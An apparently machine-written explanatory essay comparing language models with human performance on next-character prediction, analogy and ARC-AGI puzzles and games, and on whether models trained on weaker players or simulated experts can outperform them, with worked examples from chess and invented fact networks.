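The models in that study are now outdated, and a newer comparison removes two of its problems. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) repeated Shannon's experiment with 184 volunteers, who saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and kept guessing the next character until they got it right. Because they guessed single characters, they had no tokens to learn. The sentences came from news articles published after the models' training data ended.

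The number of guesses doesn't show how confident a person was, so the method gives a range for their loss. The upper end is the loss of someone who always gives their first guess the same probability, their second guess another fixed probability, and so on. The human range was 0.60 to 1.20 bits per character. Google's Gemma 3 models, before any training to follow instructions, improved from 0.98 bits for the smallest to 0.72 for the largest. The largest model's loss is well below the upper end of the human range but still inside it, so the result favours the models but isn't conclusive.

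The human figure also depends heavily on which sessions are included. Lavreniuk and colleagues first removed 30 suspiciously good sessions, because some volunteers said they could look up the sentences online. They then dropped the worst 65 percent of the rest, arguing that unpaid volunteers often lose interest.

| Worst sessions removed | Upper end of the human range, in bits per character |
|---|---|
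| None | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.38 |
| 65% (the choice in the paper) | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

People appear to be far behind every Gemma model or far ahead of all of them, depending on which sessions are included. The last rows are the least trustworthy, because selecting sessions by their scores also selects for luck.

Predicting text well also differs from predicting people's responses well. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence openings, and at least 100 people had continued each one with a single word. When three quarters of the people chose the same word, the model that matched people best gave that word a probability of only about 0.25. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people wrote nouns such as "hive" and "swarm", while one of the smaller models also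 ranked "new" among its top choices. An adjective is a sensible prediction for written text, even if few volunteers would choose one to complete a sentence.

Psychologists now find language models too good at prediction for some purposes. People read predictable words faster, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how better predictors then came to explain reading times worse, as models began to predict words that readers did not expect.

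Oh and Linzen attribute models' advantage in predicting the next word to two kinds of memory. The first is knowledge from training. A child may encounter 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens, and models are much less surprised than readers by names that take factual knowledge to predict. The second is memory of the text itself, all of which stays available to the model. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody varied the two kinds of memory separately.

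## What comparisons on invented puzzles and languages have found

Models' lead over people on web text comes partly from their larger store of facts. An invented puzzle reduces that advantage, because both models and people have to work out the rule from the material provided. Models have won some comparisons on such puzzles and lost others. GPT-3 beat university students at two kinds of puzzle in 2022, while students beat the leading models of late 2025 at another. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra outplayed typical members of the public at unfamiliar computer games.

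### Digit grids and letter strings

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used a version of GPT-3 that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as pretraining. One test, the Digit Matrices, copies the rules of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test made of pictures, but replaces the pictures with digits. Here is a simple puzzle of the same kind:

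| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 8 | 3 8 | 5 8 |
| 2 4 | 4 4 | 6 4 |
| 3 9 | 5 9 | ? |

The left digit increases by 2 from cell to cell, and the right digit stays the same within a row, so the missing cell is 7 9. Other puzzles combine up to three rules or use logic, such as a rule that the middle column contains every digit found in the outer two. The rules determine each puzzle's correct answer. GPT-3 saw each puzzle without instructions or solved examples.

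The results compare odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times those of the 40 students when both had to write the answer (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91) and 6.27 times when both chose from a list. If the students had solved 60 percent of the puzzles in each format, GPT-3 would have solved about 74 percent of the written ones and 90 percent of the multiple-choice ones.

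Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the students' lower average score, since their error rates were close to those of 80 people who had taken the original picture test in another study. But some students outscored GPT-3, and the best one answered every puzzle correctly. The result therefore supports a claim about the average student, but the puzzles were too easy to show that any model was better than the best person.

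Webb and colleagues also argue that GPT-3 found the same things difficult as people did, which they take as a sign of a human-like process. The effects were in the same direction for both, but their sizes differed. For example, some logic puzzles scramble the order of the digits within a cell, and GPT-3 depended much more heavily on this order than the students did. Scrambling cut the students' odds of solving a puzzle to about half and GPT-3's to about a sixteenth. For a player who solves 80 percent of the ordered puzzles, the first reduction would lower the score to 68 percent and the second to 19 percent.

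The other test used letter-string puzzles, such as changing *i j k l* in the way that *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*. In harder versions, the player has to apply the change to a different kind of string, such as one that repeats every letter (*i i j j k k l l*), runs backwards or uses numbers. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students, mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles.

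Each extra step of this kind multiplied the students' odds of a correct answer by about 0.66 and GPT-3's by about 0.51. By a rough calculation, if GPT-3's odds were 1.76 times the students' on the simplest puzzles, that lead would nearly vanish after two extra steps, and the students would be ahead after three. A different mix of easy and hard puzzles could therefore have changed who scored higher overall.

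### What a shuffled alphabet can settle

Critics questioned how new the letter-string problems were, because the alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in English text and such puzzles had been in print for decades before GPT-3. Hodel and West argued that similar material on the internet might explain GPT-3's success. Models' scores fell when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. In an alphabet that begins *k t b m*, for example, the letter after *b* is *m*, and a solver who answers *c* is using the ordinary order.

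Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that they had designed many of their tests from scratch, including the Digit Matrices, which put the digits 1 to 9 in unusual orders. They also pointed to puzzles that carry a pattern from letters to the meanings of words. If *p q r* becomes *p q s*, then *cold cool warm* should presumably become *cold cool hot*. It is hard to see how a model could have memorised the answers to such puzzles.

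The reply is a good answer to the charge that GPT-3 had seen the items, but it doesn't rule out practice on similar puzzles. Although the content of the Digit Matrices is new, their rules come from Raven's Progressive Matrices, one of the most widely used intelligence tests. A model trained on explanations of Raven's puzzles would have learned what kinds of rules to look for. Some of the students may also have known these rules.

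GPT-3 did outscore the students on the original problems, but the shuffled-alphabet results count against the broader conclusion that it could apply the same reasoning to any ordered sequence. The defence is that models were failing at counting, and recovered when they could run a program. This explains why the skill was narrow, but it also changes the test, because the students were compared with a model without that ability.

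Khouja and colleagues' disguised olympiad puzzles produced a similar reversal, but only on one of the two sets of averages in their paper.

### Grid puzzles based on real objects

People still did better than language models on the 200 new puzzles in *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), which were designed to test analogies between very different things. The puzzles use pairs of coloured grids, as ARC-AGI does, but the change from the first grid to the second represents a real object or event. In one puzzle, teal cells are ice, red cells are hot water and blue cells are cold water. When ice touches hot water, it melts, and both turn into cold water that fills the same number of cells as before.

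At least six students tried each puzzle, and 80 students gave 1,659 answers in total. The table shows two scores, because players sometimes found the rule but filled in one or two cells wrongly. The strict score counts these answers as wrong, and the lenient one counts them as right.

| | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|
| Average student, one attempt | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% |
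| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The models had an important advantage over the students, who had only one attempt at each puzzle. Each model had twelve attempts, using different prompts and with or without pictures, and got credit if any of them succeeded. Even so, in a comparison by puzzle, GPT-5.2 was about 10 points behind the students on the strict score, with a confidence interval from 3 to 17 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

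The answer key is less neutral. When several rules fit the examples, Chen and colleagues chose the one that seemed most natural to people. In their example, a clock puzzle, "turn the right-hand pointer by 90 degrees" and "turn the hour hand by 90 degrees" both fit. A model that picks the first rule has made no logical mistake, but it may be marked wrong. This key is reasonable for testing whether models interpret situations as people do, but it builds a human preference into the correct answers when the aim is to test who reasons better.

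One of the researchers also graded all the answers by hand and decided which mistakes were minor. Lenient grading added about 11 points to the students' score, 14 to Gemini's and only 3 to GPT-5.2's. The lenient scores would be more convincing if a second person had graded the answers without knowing which came from people. The students were already ahead on the strict scores, which depend less on judgement.

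Knowledge of the world also affects the human score. Only one of six students solved a puzzle representing Kepler's second law, under which a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A player could solve it without knowing physics by noticing that the number of purple cells stays the same. Across all puzzles, students who named a suitable analogy were more likely to answer correctly, but the correlation was only 0.39. Some students evidently solved puzzles without finding the analogy, and others found it but made a mistake on the grid.

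The models' scores may also understate their ability. Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default setting. They then built a harness that proposes several interpretations of a puzzle, writes a program for each and revises the programs after checking them against the examples. Using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 together, the harness solved 9 of 17 puzzles that the team had chosen mostly because direct prompting rarely solved them.

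The gap may be smaller or gone with current models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 percent in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grid format.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to try things, watch what changes, guess the goal and reach it. Each game has at least six levels of rising difficulty. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

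*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains how a small studio individually designed 135 games, 25 of them public and 110 private. The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing ones. To check this, they wrote programs that solved individual games, then looked for pairs that one much shorter program could solve, because such pairs were probably too similar.

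The game itself detects a win, so no answer key is needed. To make sure that players couldn't win by luck, the designers ran players that chose moves at random for up to a million steps, and required that these random players beat no level after the first.

People came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and played about nine games each. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. The organisers stopped an attempt after 30 minutes and excluded people who raced through the games looking for easy ones. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

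About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize bases its statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games on this standard. Like the 100 percent reported for ARC-AGI-2, the figure tells us little about a typical person. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished one game, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

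Finishing is only part of the score. For each level, the scoring program compares the number of actions a player took with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline actions / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, it gets 25 percent for the level. A model that takes fewer actions than the baseline can get up to 115 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. A model's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

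The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that good players couldn't match. Switching to the median raised scores by only about half a percentage point. People who never reached a level or gave up on it still don't count, so if only two of ten people finish the last level, the baseline comes from the slower of the two, who may still be much better than the average participant.

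A score of 100 percent therefore requires better than average human performance. In one seven-level public game, three of ten people finished, two completed five or six levels, and the other five completed one or none. The limit for unfinished games would cap their average score at 44 percent, however few actions they used. Applying that limit to the published results for all 25 public games gives an average human score of at most about 64 percent. The true figure must be lower, because many people also used more actions than the baseline.

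### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, a model can keep only the notes it writes. Astra used these notes to develop its own compact notation. One note recorded the lengths of several moving parts, and another listed the order in which to extend or shorten them.

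The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories to fit in the prompt. These features mattered far more than how much Astra reasoned before each move. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 percent with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

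OpenAI had raised this issue before Astra's release in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered this acceptable if reports clearly state the settings and the cost.

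News coverage often left the settings out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only the second score came from the Standard harness. The site had made the same comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

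The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems closer to equal conditions for comparing models with people. The human participants had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier reasoning without writing it down. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human player had. The match is still far from exact, because a model can retain details of earlier screens that a person would forget.

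Giving a model programming tools makes the conditions less equal. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code. It wrote programs for individual games, including one that solved mazes and another that tracked patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because people had no such tools.

A carefully designed harness can also make a weak model look strong on particular games. Before the benchmark's release, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes these results as evidence that the model could read the screens well enough to play, and that help designed around known games may not transfer to new ones.

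### Which people Astra beat

Whether either score is superhuman depends on the human reference.

| Human reference | Standard harness (62.7%) | Provider Adapter (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average person tested | Probably ahead | Ahead |
| Median person among those who completed each level | Behind | Ahead |
| Best person tested on each level | Behind | Unknown |

Astra was probably already better than the average person under the Standard harness, where it got the lower score of 62.7 percent. That score looks like a loss to humans because ARC Prize's scale puts successful players at 100 percent. The average person would score no more than about 64 percent on the public games, even before losing points for extra actions, and Astra was scored on private games, which are harder. Only human scores for the same private games could confirm that Astra did better.

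The evidence is much stronger with the Provider Adapter. In a maximum-effort run that scored 98.6 percent overall, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels and averaged 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize summarises this as beating "the median tested human", which understates the result because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level.

Astra's advantage over the best people is unknown. The total score is capped at 100 percent, so it can't show how far one excellent player leads another. ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions any participant needed on each level, but its report on Astra compares Astra only with the median. Comparing Astra's action counts with those minimums would be more informative than the overall score. It would still favour people slightly, because the best of ten attempts includes some luck and Astra would have only one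 attempt.

The Astra run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. The result supports the claim that Astra needs fewer moves than typical successful players, but it doesn't show that Astra plays better for the same money.

Practice on similar puzzles is harder to rule out. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained their models, by accident or on purpose, on many puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. During one test, Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't include the colour that each number stood for. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones to make such training less useful. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect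 everything a commercial model was trained on.

Astra may therefore have encountered thousands of artificial games before it played these, while the participants were seeing the format for the first time. But the participants also had some relevant experience, as many people have spent years playing video games. A better test of who learns unfamiliar rules faster would give Astra and new participants a fresh set of games with quite different controls and goals.

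## Training models on weaker players and simulated experts

GPT-6 Astra's results leave open whether a model can become better than the people it learned from. Experiments test this directly by training models only on sources of known skill.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define success in such an experiment exactly. Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions. Expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*), and each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *R*(*fᵢ*) is the expert's expected reward over the test questions. A model *m* transcends its experts if

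*R*(*m*) > max *R*(*fᵢ*)

The model has to beat the best expert, so a score above the experts' average is not enough.

### Why exact imitation isn't enough

Suppose every expert answers every kind of question equally often, and the model has unlimited data and copies it perfectly. This makes its probabilities the average of the experts' probabilities:

*m*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

The model's expected reward is then the average of theirs:

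*R*(*m*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ max *R*(*fᵢ*)

An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so under these assumptions the argument for an imitation ceiling is correct.

The proof applies to a model that draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. But a setting called the temperature can make the model favour its most probable answers. At temperature *τ*, the software that runs the model raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to 0 gives nearly all the probability to the most probable answer.

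Low-temperature sampling works like a vote, because it favors the answer with the highest average probability, which is the one the experts give most often. If that answer's average reward is higher than the best expert's, the model will transcend its experts at any sufficiently low temperature. This is because the model's expected reward approaches that of the most probable answer as the temperature falls.

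### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose each question has one right answer and ten wrong ones. Every expert gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and each wrong answer 8 percent of the time. A model that copies the experts exactly is also right 20 percent of the time, but its most probable answer is the right one.

| Temperature | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
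| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

If each expert always gives the same answer to a question, the vote is reliable only with a large group. Among 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer and about 8 give each wrong one, so the right answer wins well over 90 percent of the time. Among ten experts, it wins only about 37 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

A model can even outperform a single expert whose mistakes are random. If it learns only from a person who guesses A 70 percent of the time on the A/B source, it will give A a probability of 0.7. At a temperature near 0, it always guesses A, so it scores 70 percent, compared with the person's 58 percent.

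The method fails when experts share a mistake. Suppose each expert is still right 20 percent of the time, but all of them give the same wrong answer 30 percent of the time. That wrong answer is then the most probable one. The model is right 20 percent of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at a temperature near 0, so lowering the temperature makes it worse than its experts.

A few shared mistakes don't prevent transcendence over a whole test. If 30 percent of the questions have a popular wrong answer and mistakes on the rest are scattered, the model will score about 70 percent at a temperature near 0, far above the 20 percent that each expert scores.

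Shared mistakes can be common enough to defeat a real vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) shows how quickly such agreement reduces the value of extra votes. If the errors of *N* voters have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only

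*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6, and even an unlimited number are worth only 3.3.

Real models don't copy their data perfectly, and their deviations can favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to the correct solution and all the possible errors. A model that copied its data exactly would score 50 percent.

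When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent, but smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size. It fell slightly below half because the false solutions were shorter. Models did prefer the correct solution over one other false rule, so consistency alone doesn't determine the result. Still, training on this kind of data gives little protection against a mistake that everyone makes in the same way.

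### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess is a convenient test because players have ratings based on their results. On the common Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 450 points corresponds to about 93 percent.

Zhang and colleagues took games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website, and trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on those rated up to 1300, and a third on those rated up to 1500. The models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters each. They learned to predict the next character in games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data didn't include pictures of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

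At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Neither exceeded its training limit at temperature 1, as expected from the proof. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

The low temperature seems to help most by avoiding occasional serious mistakes. The researchers used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to analyse 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top-rated move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent.

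Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset, and least in the 1500 dataset. A vote is less useful when the voters agree more. But stronger players may also agree more because they find the same good moves. The measurement also leaves out much of the game, since most positions after the opening occur only once.

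Another possible explanation is that a rating of about 1500 was the best such a small model could achieve from a list of moves. All three models ended up near that rating. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), an earlier model of the same size reached only about 1300.

A larger model has also gained little from stronger examples. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a chess model with 210 million parameters on players rated 1800 or higher. It scored 1837 on a Stockfish-based scale, and further training on players rated 2200 or higher raised this to only 1890. These scores are not Lichess ratings, so we can't compare them directly with the players' ratings, but they suggest that imitating strong play without searching ahead is difficult. Researchers could separate the effects of low diversity and limited model size by training larger ChessFormers on the same three datasets.

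### What the ratings leave uncertain

The ChessFormers got their ratings from games against the chess engine Stockfish and never played people. Stockfish first played several hundred games against three Maia programs, from a family trained to play like people and already rated on Lichess. Those games gave Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

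A chess model's rating depends on its opponents. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, report that their model had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the gap arises because people resign hopeless positions while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. If the same pattern holds for the ChessFormers, their games against Stockfish may understate how well they would do against people.

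Even a rating from Lichess may reflect few games against people. The model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) had a higher rating in blitz, a fast form of chess, than 51 percent of Lichess players, but only 13 percent of its blitz games were against people.

The human ratings also include the effect of the clock. Badanin found that 24.5 percent of blitz games on Lichess end when a player runs out of time, which could not happen to a ChessFormer. A person rated 1000 might therefore do much better without a clock. Ratings also lag behind the skill of players who are improving quickly, so the best person in a dataset may be stronger than its rating limit suggests.

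These problems probably don't fully explain a gap of 450 points. They could more easily explain the lead of about 200 points for the model trained on players rated up to 1300. A stronger test would have the ChessFormers play people from the training population with no time limit on either side.

Earlier evidence also supports this. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) explain that Maia inspired the experiment. The version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500.

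### A model that plays badly on purpose

A newer version, Maia-2, predicts the move that a player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. Researchers can use it to check whether a model can contain chess knowledge that the weak player it imitates lacks. For *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at its lowest rating setting but the best move at higher ones.

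Simple classifiers trained on Maia-2's internal states detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, with an average accuracy of about 96 percent. For the typical concept, accuracy varied by less than a percentage point between rating settings. Maia-2 still represented threats internally when it played like a beginner who overlooked them.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal states into moves. On positions they had held back, the model's success at finding the best move at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

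The result supports Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress who copies another person's errors, but it isn't a case of transcendence, because Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones and the retraining showed it the best moves. We would need the same experiment on a model trained only on weak players to know whether it understands more than they do.

### Simulated experts and invented facts

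Simulated experts let researchers control what each expert knows. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues took a network of facts from Wikidata and had a language model invent names for everything in it. The resulting network had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss".

Each simulated expert received a copy of the network in which a program had replaced some facts with false ones of the same type. The expert then used fixed sentence patterns to produce paragraphs about randomly chosen entities. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs and tested it by having it complete sentences about the true facts. Before this training, GPT-2 had learned English from ordinary text but had not been trained on the invented names.

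In the first experiment, each expert knew the same share of the facts, and a program chose each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent, GPT-2's accuracy stayed close to 20 percent at temperature 1 but exceeded 80 percent when the model always gave its most probable answer. Abreu and colleagues call this effect skill denoising.

### Experts who write about what they know

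A model can also benefit when experts write mostly about their own subjects. This breaks the assumption that every expert answers every kind of question equally often, so even a model that imitates them exactly at temperature 1 can outperform any one of them.

Suppose there are two experts, *a* and *b*. On question *x*, their expected rewards are *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, and they supply shares *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ of the training text, which add up to 1. A model that imitates this text exactly earns *g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*ᵦ*r*ᵦ. Subtracting each expert's reward gives the model's lead on that question:

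- Lead over *a*: *g*ᵦ(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)
- Lead over *b*: *g*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

The model transcends both experts only if each lead is positive when averaged over the test questions. Their sum must then be positive too:

average of (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) > 0

For the model to outperform the experts, each expert has to write more, on balance, where they are better. For example, if two experts each score 90 percent on their own subject and 50 percent on the other's, and each supplies 80 percent of the text on their own subject, the model scores 82 percent on both subjects, while each expert averages 70 percent.

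The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a large lead over one expert can hide a deficit against the other:

| | Expert *a* | Expert *b* | Share of text from *a* | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| Medicine | 80% | 85% | 10% | 84.5% |
| Average | 85% | 47.5% | | 83.25% |

Each expert writes more than the other about the subject they know better, and the average in this condition is 0.34. But the model does worse than expert *a* because the text on law includes some of *b*'s bad answers.

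Abreu and colleagues tested this effect, which they call skill selection, by dividing the facts into 5,000 clusters and giving each expert different accuracy in different clusters. If an expert has probability *s* of being right about facts in a cluster, the expert writes down each of those facts with probability

*αs* + (1 − *α*)

With *α* = 1, an expert who is right 5 percent of the time in a cluster writes down only 5 percent of that cluster's facts. With *α* = 0.8, the same expert writes down 24 percent, which adds many more false statements to the training data.

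Each expert knew 1 percent of all facts in some runs and 10 percent in others. In both cases, GPT-2 reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy rose as *α* increased.

Abreu and colleagues present selective writing as a remedy for shared misconceptions, and it can work. Suppose 5 people know an answer and 95 share the same mistake. If 90 percent of the first group write about the question and only 4 percent of the second do, the correct answer will still appear more often. But in the experiment, as the paper describes it, a program chose each expert's errors separately, so the results show that selective writing helps but don't test whether it overcomes a mistake that most experts share.

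### Combining facts from different experts

In the last experiment, the model had to answer questions that no single expert could. One expert might know who wrote the screenplay of an invented film, while another knows which award that writer won. The model had to name the award when given only the film. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation".

The experiment used a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. Besides the experts' paragraphs, its training data included up to 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. The test used about 65,000 combinations of facts known to different experts.

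| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing baseline | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied wording in the paragraphs | 37% |
| Naming the linking entity before answering | Over 60% |

The model had learned almost all the individual facts, so it failed mainly at combining them. Naming the linking entity split the problem into two questions, each of which at least one expert could answer.

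The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect models to combine facts. Memorising every combined fact takes one entry per example, while combining requires only the individual facts and a rule for joining them. A model biased towards smaller solutions should therefore switch to combining once there are enough examples. This experiment had 80,000 examples and only 54,500 individual facts, but standard training still reached only 34 percent. Either the joining rule is hard to learn or the model's bias towards simple solutions is weaker than the theory assumes.

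### Beating each expert and beating the group

These experiments refute the broad claim that a model trained on human output can't outperform the people who produced it. They don't show that it can outperform those people working together, because a group could get the same three results by taking a vote, referring each question to the member who knows the subject, or having two members combine their facts.

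Zhang and Malach illustrate denoising with an audience of players rated 1000 who call out moves to a beginner. The beginner follows the most popular suggestion and plays better than anyone in the audience. Nobody has measured how well such an audience would play against a ChessFormer, and the theory gives no reason to expect the model to win. With 100 simulated experts, choosing their most common answer would probably have beaten GPT-2, because the right answer had about 20 votes and the wrong votes were spread over many entities.

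*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the best ways of pooling several models' forecasts beat every individual model. But a prediction market, which pools the judgements of people betting on the outcome, outperformed every model by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. The comparison used the market's probability at each model's training cutoff, so the market had no advantage from later news.

The simulated experts also make transcendence easier than people would, because a program gave them independent errors or clear specialities, while people read the same books and often believe the same myths. The chess gains are smaller, but they are more important evidence than their size might suggest because real players made the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors, and report no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise. Abreu and colleagues' three categories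 also exclude the discovery of new skills.

### Learning from a chess engine

Some chess models play far better than the ChessFormers because they learned from a far stronger player. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to predict these estimates. The model plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

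The model's rating of 2895 against people is at grandmaster level, but it is not evidence about the imitation ceiling. Although people played the games, all the judgements the model learned from came from Stockfish, which is much stronger than any person. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the engine's April 2026 rating as 3652 on a list for chess programs.

The model was weaker than the engine that labelled its training moves, a version of Stockfish given 50 milliseconds for each. In games against other programs, Stockfish had a Lichess rating of 2713 and the model had a rating of 2299, more than 400 points lower. Stockfish's rating shouldn't be compared with the model's rating against humans, because the opponents were different. Ruoss and colleagues think that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model that significantly outperforms the engine it learns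 from.

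## What a narrow superhuman result supports

The chess model that learned from Stockfish plays better than almost anyone, but its skill at chess is clearly not evidence that it could practise law. People can more easily read too much into a language model's score, because its tests have names such as "reasoning" and the model can discuss almost any subject. In the earlier example, a model scored 85 percent on 400 questions about invented languages, while people averaged 72 percent. Assuming the test was sound, readers might draw any of five conclusions, listed here from most modest to boldest.

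| The model is better than people at | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These 400 questions | The test itself |
| Any question the generator can produce | Random samples of questions and people, with an estimate of the error |
| Working out a grammar from examples | Checks for shortcuts, and other tests of the same ability with a different design |
| Related tasks, such as deciphering an unfamiliar code | A comparison with people on those tasks |
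| Intellectual work in general | Comparisons on a wide range of work, including long projects without an answer key |
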